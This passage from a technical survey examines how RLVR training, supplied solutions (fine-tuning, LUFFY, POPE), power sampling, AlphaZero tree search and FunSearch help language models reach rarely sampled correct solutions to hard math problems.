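where $\bar\rho$ is the share of all paths that it can learn to avoid. This bound is too optimistic, because it leaves out the attempts needed to see the wrong answers in the first place. If the algorithm can avoid every path to a wrong answer it has seen, the formula gives a wait of one attempt, although it may have to see every wrong answer once before it finds the right one. With fewer than 50 distinct answers, that is still a short wait. The difficulty in practice is the avoiding, since a real model seldom drops an answer completely after one failure, and penalising a wrong answer can also suppress a useful first half that it shares with the correct solution.

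Song and colleagues tested their corrected bonuses on 996 questions, each of which the Llama model had failed 512 times. The bonuses increased the number of questions solved during training by more than they had on easier sets. However, the success probability on a question could still be as high as 0.6% after 512 failures, so these gains may come mostly from moderately rare solutions. Training on these questions did not meaningfully improve performance on the test problems, with or without a bonus.

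Reinforcing similar responses can work even when there is no common wrong answer to overcome. Suppose a model always uses algebra on a certain geometry problem, and one response draws an extra line in the figure before going wrong. The verifier gives it zero, but a bonus makes extra lines more common, and a later response may draw the right one. As with practice on easier problems, the effect on the success probability $s$ is proportional to $s$, and it is negative if the new response leads away from the solution. The bonus doesn't indicate whether the new response helps, because an irrelevant line, a digression or a switch to another language may be just as new as the decisive idea.

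Tuyls and colleagues also tried using novelty to influence which token the model samples next. At every position, their program measures how different the text would be from earlier responses if each likely token were added, and raises the scores of the more novel tokens. This can favour a continuation that the model has never produced, but it needs at least one extra pass through the network per token. On 200 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, the method solved fewer than plain sampling when given few attempts, and more only beyond about 500 to 650 attempts.

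Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which Xie, Foster and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds exploration into the training objective through optimism, the principle of treating untried options as if they were as good as the evidence allows. It trains on pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other, and adds a term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\alpha \ln \pi(y' \mid x), \qquad y' \text{ sampled from the reference model } q$$

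This term pushes probability away from what the reference model usually writes. The reason lies in the ideal solution under a KL penalty, which satisfies

$$\lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{q(y)} = r(y) - \lambda \ln Z$$

The quantity $\lambda \ln Z$ is the best value the objective can reach. Comparing two responses reveals only the difference between their rewards, so $\lambda \ln Z$ cancels and the comparisons can't determine it. If two policies explain the comparisons equally well, the one that gives the reference model's responses less probability implies a larger gap between $\lambda \ln Z$ and the rewards of those responses. XPO favors that policy, which amounts to assuming that better responses remain to be found.

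According to Tuyls and colleagues, researchers have tested XPO and its relatives only on learning from human preferences. Foster and colleagues' result on training objectives suggests that a faithful implementation may be computationally infeasible. On a hard mathematics problem, nearly all the responses the reference model rarely writes are wrong, so a model trained with an optimistic bonus would have many wrong answers to try.

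### Giving rare successes more weight

Other methods leave failures unrewarded and change how much each success counts. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, reward a set of $k$ responses if at least one of them is correct. In the simplest version, every response in the set shares the result, so a wrong response can get credit for a correct neighbour. A better version averages over all possible sets of $k$ from the $N$ sampled responses. If $w$ of these are wrong, the average reward of a set is

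$$\bar R = 1 - \binom{w}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

and the advantage of a correct response works out as $\sqrt{(1-\bar R)/\bar R}$. For 16 responses and $k = 4$, it compares with ordinary GRPO as follows.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each in GRPO | Advantage of each in pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 0.48 | 0 |

Pass@4 training gives almost no weight to problems that the model already solves most of the time, so hard problems account for more of the update. A group with no correct response still contributes nothing to the update.

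Chen and colleagues argue that the objective encourages a model to produce $k$ different candidate solutions. On a single problem it doesn't do so directly, because the gradient of pass@k is

$$\nabla\big(1-(1-s)^k\big) = k(1-s)^{k-1}\,\nabla s$$

which points in the same direction as the gradient of $s$. Variety pays only across problems that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose 60% of such problems need method A and 40% need method B. Always using A gives the best pass@1, 60%, but also a pass@8 of only 60%. Choosing each method half the time lowers pass@1 to 50% and raises pass@8 to 99.6%. Training for pass@k therefore gives the model a reason to keep the minority method that ordinary training would eliminate.

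In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training improved pass@1 early and then stalled. Pass@k training kept raising pass@k without reducing pass@1. Drawing overlapping sets from 32 responses achieved about the same pass@k as dividing 128 responses into separate sets.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, give correct responses more reward if the current policy considers them improbable. They rank the responses in a group by likelihood and scale the rewards by rank. A simple rule of this kind is

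$$r_i = V_i\left(1 - b\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

where $V_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the ranks run from 1 for the most likely response to $G$ for the least likely. With $b = 0.25$ and $G = 16$, the most likely response earns 0.77 if it is correct and the least likely earns 1. Incoherent text earns nothing unless it passes the verifier, so this method avoids the noisy-TV problem. It also counteracts the tendency of common successes to crowd out rare ones, since even a group of 16 correct responses now favours the less likely ones. But a response can be unlikely because of its wording alone, and the rule then rewards an odd style instead of a rare method.

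Tuyls and colleagues compared their bonus with the reward for unlikely successes. A model trained with their bonus needed a quarter to half as many attempts to match the other method's pass@256. On the AIME, however, the reward for unlikely successes was slightly better up to 64 attempts.

### Steering the model towards named strategies

A prompt can change what the model samples before any reward is involved. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee and colleagues add a short hint to the problem, such as "Generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem". GPT-4o mini wrote two hints for each problem, and nobody checked whether they were useful. Half the time the model responds without a hint, and otherwise it gets one of the two at random.

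A hint that raises the success probability reduces the average number of attempts needed for a success by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts without help, but in 5% of attempts when given the right hint out of two. If a quarter of the responses get that hint, the average success probability is about 1.3%. A group of 8 responses then has a 10% chance of containing a success, compared with 0.08% without hints.

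Responses with different hints are not directly comparable, so Lee and colleagues split the advantage into two parts. Before a final rescaling, a response with reward $r_i$ and hint $g$ gets

$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r_g) + \gamma\,(\bar r_g - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r_g$ is the average reward with that hint and $\bar r$ is the average of the whole group. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the usual GRPO numerator, and a smaller value favours successes with less reliable hints. If one hint works in three of four attempts and another in one of four, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a success 0.375 with the first hint and 0.625 with the second. Because users won't supply hints, a further term trains the model to write the successful responses when it sees only the original problem.

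With hints and 8 responses per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reached an average accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as the best GRPO run, which used 32 responses. GRPO was ahead on three of the five benchmarks, but the run with hints used a fifth of the tokens and about a third of the computation. Randomly chosen hints worked better than the top-ranked ones, which suggests that variety mattered more than the quality of any single hint. Some of the benefit may come from the other model's ability to identify relevant theorems.

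Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, looked for strategies the model already has. They grouped the base model's responses by their hidden states, wrote a general instruction for each type of reasoning and kept the five that reliably changed how the model worked. One was to break the problem into steps, and another was to start from what the answer must satisfy and reason backwards. On any given problem, the model mostly used one of these five strategies.

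Cui and colleagues then took the problems where every response in the first group had failed and gave the model the same number of extra attempts under each of several conditions. These included no instruction, an instruction to use the strategy it already preferred, and an instruction to use the best of the other four. With the best alternative, the model solved substantially more of these problems than it did with no instruction or with its preferred strategy. They conclude that many all-failure groups come from repeating one strategy, not from a lack of ability.

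However, the best alternative was identified only afterwards, from the results. If four strategies each had a 10% chance of rescuing a problem, the best of the four would appear to succeed 34% of the time if the same attempts were used both to choose it and to score it. The test therefore measures how much a perfect choice of strategy could gain, and may overstate even that.

One of their printed examples also has a different explanation. Asked for the area of a triangle, the model first uses coordinates and gets the wrong answer because of a sign error in a slope, then succeeds with standard formulas. With the right sign, the coordinates give the correct area, so another attempt with the same strategy could have succeeded too.

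Their training results avoid the problem of choosing with hindsight. For each problem, the algorithm makes two attempts with each of the five instructions and two without any. It then assigns about ten more attempts to the conditions most likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures. It also uses successful responses to train the model to work without the instruction. The researchers tested the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without instructions, on new problems that the base model had failed 16 times.

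| Training method | Share of failed problems solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 17% |
| Five general instructions not derived from the model | 19% |
| The model's own strategies with adaptive allocation | 26% |

All three methods used the same average number of responses in training. For 73% of the rescued problems, the model's first correct solution used a strategy other than the one the base model preferred, which supports the explanation that it had learned to switch. But 16 failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem, so many of these problems were probably just difficult for it. The method also depends on the model already having a suitable strategy, since an instruction to work backwards won't help if the model doesn't know the theorem it needs.

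## What changes when correct solutions come from outside the model?

In plain RLVR, the model has to write a correct solution before training can reinforce it. Developers can instead train the model to imitate a solution from a textbook, a person or a stronger model, so the model doesn't have to find one itself first. But a person or another model must already be able to solve the problem, and the model being trained may learn to copy the solution without learning to solve similar problems.

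### Why imitation doesn't have to wait

Take the earlier policy that chooses between right and wrong, with a score difference $z$ and a success probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Supervised fine-tuning raises the logarithm of the supplied solution's probability, and its gradient is

$$\frac{d \ln p}{dz} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = 1-p$$

Training on a supplied correct solution gives a gradient of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model samples a correct response. In reinforcement learning, the model gets this update only when it samples a correct response itself, so the expected gradient is $p(1-p)$. The supplied solution's gradient is therefore $1/p$ times as large. At $p = 0.001$, it is 0.999, compared with 0.000999 for reinforcement learning.

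With imitation, the success probability changes at the speed $p(1-p)^2$, and the time to go from $p_0$ to one half is

$$t = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + 2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0}$$

| Starting probability | Time with the model's own samples | Time with a supplied solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,027 | 14.8 |

The time now grows with the logarithm of $1/p_0$, so starting from a probability 1,000 times lower adds only about 7 units.

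A real solution has many tokens, and fine-tuning trains all of them at once. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so each token contributes its own gradient, however improbable the others are. The earlier example solution depends on ten choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, so sampling would produce it once in ten billion attempts. If each choice has its own score, imitation takes about 7.5 units of time to raise all ten probabilities to 0.8. The model then solves the problem on 11% of attempts, and 84% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, so RLVR can continue the training.

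This calculation covers only the problem whose solution the model has seen. A model could get the same result by memorising that solution, so only tests on new problems can show whether its ability has improved.

### Distilled models on new problems

Distillation trains a model on the responses of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with the pretrained model it started from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the pretrained model's at every k tested, whereas Oat-Zero, an RLVR model with the same starting point, lost its lead as the number of attempts increased. The researchers conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns. But the distilled model and Oat-Zero were trained on different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

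AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, two of the RLVR models whose gains and losses Wu and colleagues counted, both started from the same distilled model. Imitation had therefore widened the range of problems these models could solve in practice before RLVR began.

In another, more closely matched test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, once by supervised fine-tuning and once with *DAPO*. On Minerva, *DAPO* led 40.81% to 36.03% with one attempt per problem. The two were almost level at 16 attempts, and at 256 the fine-tuned model led 66.91% to 55.15%. The pattern was similar on most of the other benchmarks.

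| Benchmark | Before training, 256 attempts | Fine-tuned, 256 attempts | *DAPO*, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |

*DAPO* leads by one problem on the 2024 AIME. On the other five benchmarks together, the fine-tuned model solved 97 problems that the pretrained model had not and failed on 46 that the pretrained model had solved, while *DAPO* gained 45 and lost 110. Yang's experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave a similar result, with only the model fine-tuned on supplied solutions staying ahead of its base model.

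Wu and colleagues used the same problems in both runs but gave fine-tuning more information. Fine-tuning used worked solutions, while *DAPO* used only the final answers, to check the model's responses. They name the dataset, DeepMath-103K, but don't say who or what wrote its solutions. If a stronger model wrote them, fine-tuning's lead at 256 attempts may partly reflect that model's knowledge. The test shows that the starting model could learn to solve more problems than *DAPO* taught it to, but it doesn't show that imitation would do as well without a stronger teacher.

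### When copying does harm

Imitation can also make a model worse. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 hard problems on which the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed all 128 attempts. They trained the model on these problems in several ways. One run fine-tuned it on complete human-written solutions. Another used the opening of each human solution, followed by a successful completion that the model had written.

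| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning on human openings and the model's completions | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

After fine-tuning on the complete solutions, only 2% of the model's attempts at the problems it had trained on were correct, and its AIME score fell by 14 points. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style between human solutions and the model's own reasoning. Many passes over the solutions made the model memorise them, which left little variety for later reinforcement learning. Stopping the fine-tuning early left the model unable to write reliably in either the human style or its own. Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning solved almost no more hard problems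 than reinforcement learning alone.

The first row also shows that the model could occasionally solve some of these problems before training, despite the 128 failures, which explains how plain GRPO could make progress on them.

### Fine-tuning only where the model fails

A developer can restrict imitation to hard problems if it helps with those and damages performance on others. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang et al., 2025) compared two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained by fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning, on 1,000 questions sorted by how often the original model had solved them in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the original model had solved at least three times, and fine-tuning did better on those it had never solved. But the fine-tuned model failed some questions that the original had answered correctly, and it wrote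 longer responses at every level of difficulty.

Some of these changes are due to luck in the first eight attempts, but that luck affects both copies equally, so the difference between the copies is better evidence than the change in either one.

ReLIFT runs ordinary GRPO and identifies groups in which every response fails. For each of those problems, it takes a solution from DeepSeek-R1, checks the final answer and stores the solution. Once it has enough solutions for a batch, it performs one fine-tuning step and returns to GRPO. The fine-tuning objective includes a small reward for entropy so that the model doesn't become too certain of the supplied text. As the model improves, fewer groups fail completely and the fine-tuning steps become rarer.

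ReLIFT used 8,640 supplied solutions, although the training set had about 46,000. It averaged 52.6% accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks and one test of general knowledge and reasoning, higher than fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, or one followed by the other. This average is weaker evidence about practical reach than Wu and colleagues' counts at 256 attempts.

### Whole solutions inside a GRPO group

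Another way to combine the two is to put a supplied solution directly into the group that GRPO scores. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LUFFY, which groups seven responses from the model with one from DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY computes the advantage as the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. The supplied solution gets an advantage of 0.875 if all seven of the model's responses fail but only 0.125 if six of them succeed, so the model imitates most strongly on problems it can't solve.

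The difficulty is how to weight a response that the model didn't write. The goal is to improve the average reward of the policy's own responses, and an average over those can be computed from another source's responses if each one is weighted by the importance ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\phi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\phi$ is the source's probability of writing response $y$ to problem $x$. Suppose a teacher uses the decisive strategy in 20% of its solutions and the model uses it once in a million. Each of these solutions then gets a weight of about 0.000005. Multiplied by 20%, this gives one in a million, the same total weight the strategy would have if the model had to sample it. An exact correction therefore cancels the advantage of imitation. The algorithm sees the solution often, but learns almost nothing from it each time.

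Clipping can also limit how quickly a rare token's probability rises. If the software treats the supplied solution as though the current policy had written it, every probability ratio starts at 1 and the usual limit of a 20% increase per round applies. If the problem comes up six times during training, a token with probability 0.001 can then reach only about 0.003, ignoring the effects of other updates.

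LUFFY drops clipping for the supplied solution and computes the ratio token by token, which avoids multiplying hundreds of small numbers together. It also sets $\phi$ to 1, as if the teacher had been certain of every token, so it doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. Those are awkward to compute when the two models divide text into tokens differently. The weight is then the model's own probability $p$ for the token, and the gradient on the token's score is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The slow start therefore returns, but separately for each token instead of for the whole solution.

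In Yan and colleagues' experiments, this version learned quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary RLVR and its accuracy ended up about the same. They found that the model reinforced the supplied tokens it already favoured and neglected the unlikely ones. LUFFY therefore replaces the ratio $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

This multiplies the gradient by $f'(p) = \gamma/(p+\gamma)^2$. The table compares the resulting gradients, before multiplication by the advantage.

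| Model's probability for the token | Fine-tuning | Ratio $p$ | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0098 |

LUFFY shifts emphasis from routine tokens to moderately unlikely ones, but it multiplies the gradient by at most $1/\gamma$, or 10. A token with a probability of one in a million gets a gradient of only 0.00001. A smaller $\gamma$ would help such tokens more and give less weight to tokens with probabilities around 0.1. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which used LUFFY as a comparison method, also chose $\gamma = 0.1$ after trying 0.01 and 0.2.

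Yan and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1's solutions. They tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests in other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| RLVR | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

Fine-tuning nearly matched RLVR in mathematics but was 10 points behind in other subjects. Yan and colleagues attribute this gap to superficial imitation of the supplied solutions. The fine-tuned model still scored far higher than before training, so this isn't forgetting in the usual sense. LUFFY beat RLVR by 4.6 points in mathematics but by only 0.5 in other subjects.

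The strongest evidence that supplied solutions can replace missing successes comes from training Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems. Its training reward collapsed to zero with RLVR alone but rose steadily with LUFFY. However, Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on their own hard problems, where they used human-written solutions. As with fine-tuning, the source of the solutions may matter as much as the algorithm.

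### Giving the model only the opening

Qu and colleagues' method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), puts the opening of a human solution into the prompt and asks the model to continue it. In the example with ten choices, an opening that settles eight of them raises the success probability from one in ten billion to 1%. About 15% of groups of 16 would then contain at least one success.

Placing the opening in the prompt avoids the problem with importance ratios. The algorithm doesn't train the model to produce the opening's tokens, so their low probability doesn't weaken the update. The current policy writes everything after the opening, so the ratios for those tokens start at 1, as in ordinary GRPO. The model also doesn't have to copy a human writing style.

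Qu and colleagues choose the opening by trying several evenly spaced cut-off points and keeping the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. They train on equal numbers of problems with and without openings, because the model won't have this help later. In the ten-choice example, a model that learned only the last two choices would have a one in 100 million chance of getting the other eight right by itself.

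Qu and colleagues think the skill can transfer because reasoning models often revisit earlier steps. When a response restates or rebuilds part of the opening, it contains those ideas in the model's own words, and training reinforces them along with the rest of the response. The model also learns to finish the solution from points it might reach by itself.

They tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. Measured by pass@32, the model then did better on problems with openings but worse on the same problems without them. This supports their account, though the new instruction may also have changed the responses in other ways. It also shows that a model can do better with help while less of the skill carries over to unaided attempts. Lee and colleagues had addressed this risk more directly in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, by training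 the model to write its successful responses without the hint.

The scores below are for problems without openings. Each cell gives the result of GRPO alone and then of GRPO with POPE.

| Training problems | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 49.6% → 53.1% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
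| 256 hard, 256 easier | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 57.2% → 58.8% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easier | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 61.9% → 62.0% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

Adding easier problems made plain GRPO much worse on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the competition between problems that Schaul and colleagues had described. POPE prevented most of the decline. Entropy bonuses, looser clipping and training for pass@k did not make more of the hard problems solvable in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

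The hard problems were in the training set, so these gains could partly come from memorising particular solutions. The AIME and HMMT, another American mathematics competition, are better tests of general skill. POPE's advantage on these competitions ranges from 0.1 to 6.8 points and is small on the AIME once the training set includes easier problems.

POPE also needs a solution to every hard problem, although it uses only part of each. For some problems, none of the openings that Qu and colleagues tried led to a success, so they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They expect openings may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. Developers might then have to train the model on the solution itself, which risks the memorisation and instability that POPE was designed to avoid.

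## How does search reach what plain sampling misses?

No one can supply a worked solution to an unsolved problem, so the alternative is to spend more computation on it and choose more carefully what to try next. Search methods differ in where their candidates come from (the proposal distribution), how they evaluate each candidate, what information they keep from earlier ones, and whether the gain is stored in the network's weights.

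### Sampling more, and sampling from a sharper distribution

The simplest search is repeated sampling, which draws every candidate from the unchanged model and checks it with the verifier. In the pass@k comparisons, a base model with hundreds of attempts per problem often solved more problems than its RLVR-trained version did with one, so repeated sampling can work well if a verifier is available when the model is used. But it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

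Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed the proposal distribution without any training. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole responses with probabilities

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the value they mostly use, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature to 0.25 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but one token at a time. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. At the low temperature, A has weight $0.4^4$ and B has weight $0.6^4$, so the model chooses A 16% of the time. With power sampling, B's weight is instead $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$, and the model chooses A 61% of the time because A leads to the most probable complete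 response.

No program can add up the fourth powers for all possible responses, so the method approximates the distribution. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then replaces the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}\, g(y \mid y')}{\pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, g(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

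where $g(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. After ten such steps, it adds the next block. The rule uses only the model's own probabilities, so the method needs no verifier. For responses of 679 tokens, the average in one of their tests, it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on math problems. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final response per problem.

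| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, which the training had not covered. But on MATH500, the low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. The largest advantage over GRPO was 59.8 points, in programming with Phi-3.5-mini, but this is weak evidence about RLVR because GRPO training had lowered the base model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

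With many attempts per problem, power sampling solved about as many MATH500 problems as the base model, while GRPO solved fewer. Power sampling therefore avoided the narrowing that often follows RLVR, but it didn't extend what the base model could solve.

Sharpening generally can't help with a solution to which the model assigns low probability. If a correct response is a tenth as likely as a wrong one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the correct one a ten-thousandth as likely. The power also applies to each response separately, so a strategy that the model words in a million ways becomes less likely than one it always words the same way, even if the two started with the same total probability. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), an exponent of 1.5 raised pass@k, but pass@k fell as the exponent grew. On GPQA, an ordinary best-of-N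 method, which picks one of several independent samples, also did better than *Power-SMC* (2026), a version of power sampling that runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original.

Results on harder problems are weaker. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH500 it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR reached 84.4%. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 400 of the 500 problems, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. On the AIME it brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most probable token. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the 8,192-token limit may partly explain this result.

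Like Meng and colleagues, the same researchers also put some of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's responses. They did this wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%. When they kept the RLVR model's opening word but used the base model's most likely token at the later positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. RLVR had changed which tokens were most likely, and making the base model choose its existing top tokens more consistently did not reproduce that change.

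### Tree search in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised professional commentators and turned out to be strong. AlphaGo's policy network, which had first learned from human games, reportedly estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it. In a talk about their paper, Yue and colleagues use move 37 as their example of a strategy that a program discovered by itself, and ask whether RLVR has produced anything comparable.

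AlphaZero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing against itself. Its network gives every legal move a prior probability, which *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) compares to a first glance at the board. The network also estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Each simulation in AlphaZero's search starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the value of every move on the line.

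At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

This is the PUCT rule, for "polynomial upper confidence tree". $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $P(a)$ is its prior probability, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the position. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes a program of this kind for limited hardware, sets the exploration constant $c$ to 1.5. The second term resembles a count-based bonus but is proportional to the prior.

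A move with a very low prior can therefore wait a long time for its first visit. Suppose one favourite has nearly all the prior probability, and another move has a prior of 0.0001, like the figure reported for move 37. If the two look equally good, the search first tries the rare move after about 10,000 visits, which is also the average wait when drawing moves at random from the prior. If the rare move looks 0.1 worse, its bonus has to make up the difference:

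$$1.5 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{N} = 0.1, \qquad N \approx 444{,}000$$

This leaves out the small bonus that the favourite still receives. The number of visits needed grows with the inverse square of the prior, so a prior of 0.00001 would require about 44 million. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move during training. *Chess AI* (2021) shows that AlphaZero's exploration constant grows slowly with the number of visits, which reduces the number needed but still leaves it far above 800.

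Tree search, like plain sampling, can miss a good move because it never tries it. Once it has tried the move, it has an advantage because it examines the replies and corrects a misleading initial estimate. Plain sampling from a language model doesn't use the result of one attempt to improve the next.

AlphaZero deals with low priors by adding noise. Before each search, it mixes the priors of the moves in the current position with random numbers $d(a)$ that add up to 1:

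$$P'(a) = 0.75\,P(a) + 0.25\,d(a)$$

*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), which reports a similar program for another board game, gives the share of noise in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, as 0.25. The random numbers come from a Dirichlet distribution, set for Go so that nearly all of them are tiny and a few are large. On an empty board with 361 legal moves, a given move receives at least a fifth of the noise in about one search in 1,000. Its prior then rises to at least 0.05, and the search tries it within a few dozen visits, even if it looks 0.1 worse than the favourite. The chance of receiving that much noise is the same whether the move's original prior is 0.0001 or $10^{-8}$.

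The noise has drawbacks. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that random exploration makes AlphaZero play its training games with a weaker policy. AlphaZero also adds the noise only to the current position, so it doesn't directly help the search find an unlikely move several turns ahead. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes another way to add variety, which is to start about half of the training games from archived positions with interesting alternatives left to explore, and the rest from short random openings.

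Training then stores the search's results in the network. The policy learns to match the share of visits each move received, not just to repeat the move played. If a move has a prior of 0.02 and receives 600 of 800 visits, its training target is 0.75. The next search in a similar position starts with a higher prior for that move and can use its visits to look further ahead.

### Evolving programs

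A search can also change a language model's proposal distribution by changing its prompt. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, did this with a system called FunSearch, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It searches for a program that constructs a good solution, rather than for the solution itself. A person supplies a scoring function and usually an outline of the program, and the language model writes the central function. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of this function, with the lower-scoring one first, and ends with the header of a third. The model continues the pattern by writing the third version, and FunSearch scores it and stores it if it runs correctly.

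The score works like the clicks in the ten-step lock, and the search carries each improvement into later prompts. If the best program needs five improvements that each raise the score, and the model makes each one in 1 of 100 attempts, the search takes about 500 attempts instead of the ten billion that plain sampling would need to produce all five at once.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three values per coordinate, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took on the order of a million sampled programs. Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set, so a single run had about a 3% chance of finding it.

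A search that always built on the highest-scoring program could get stuck on one that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore divides its programs into separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from a surviving one. Within an island, it groups programs that score the same on every test input and draws from different groups, so one common solution doesn't fill all the prompts.

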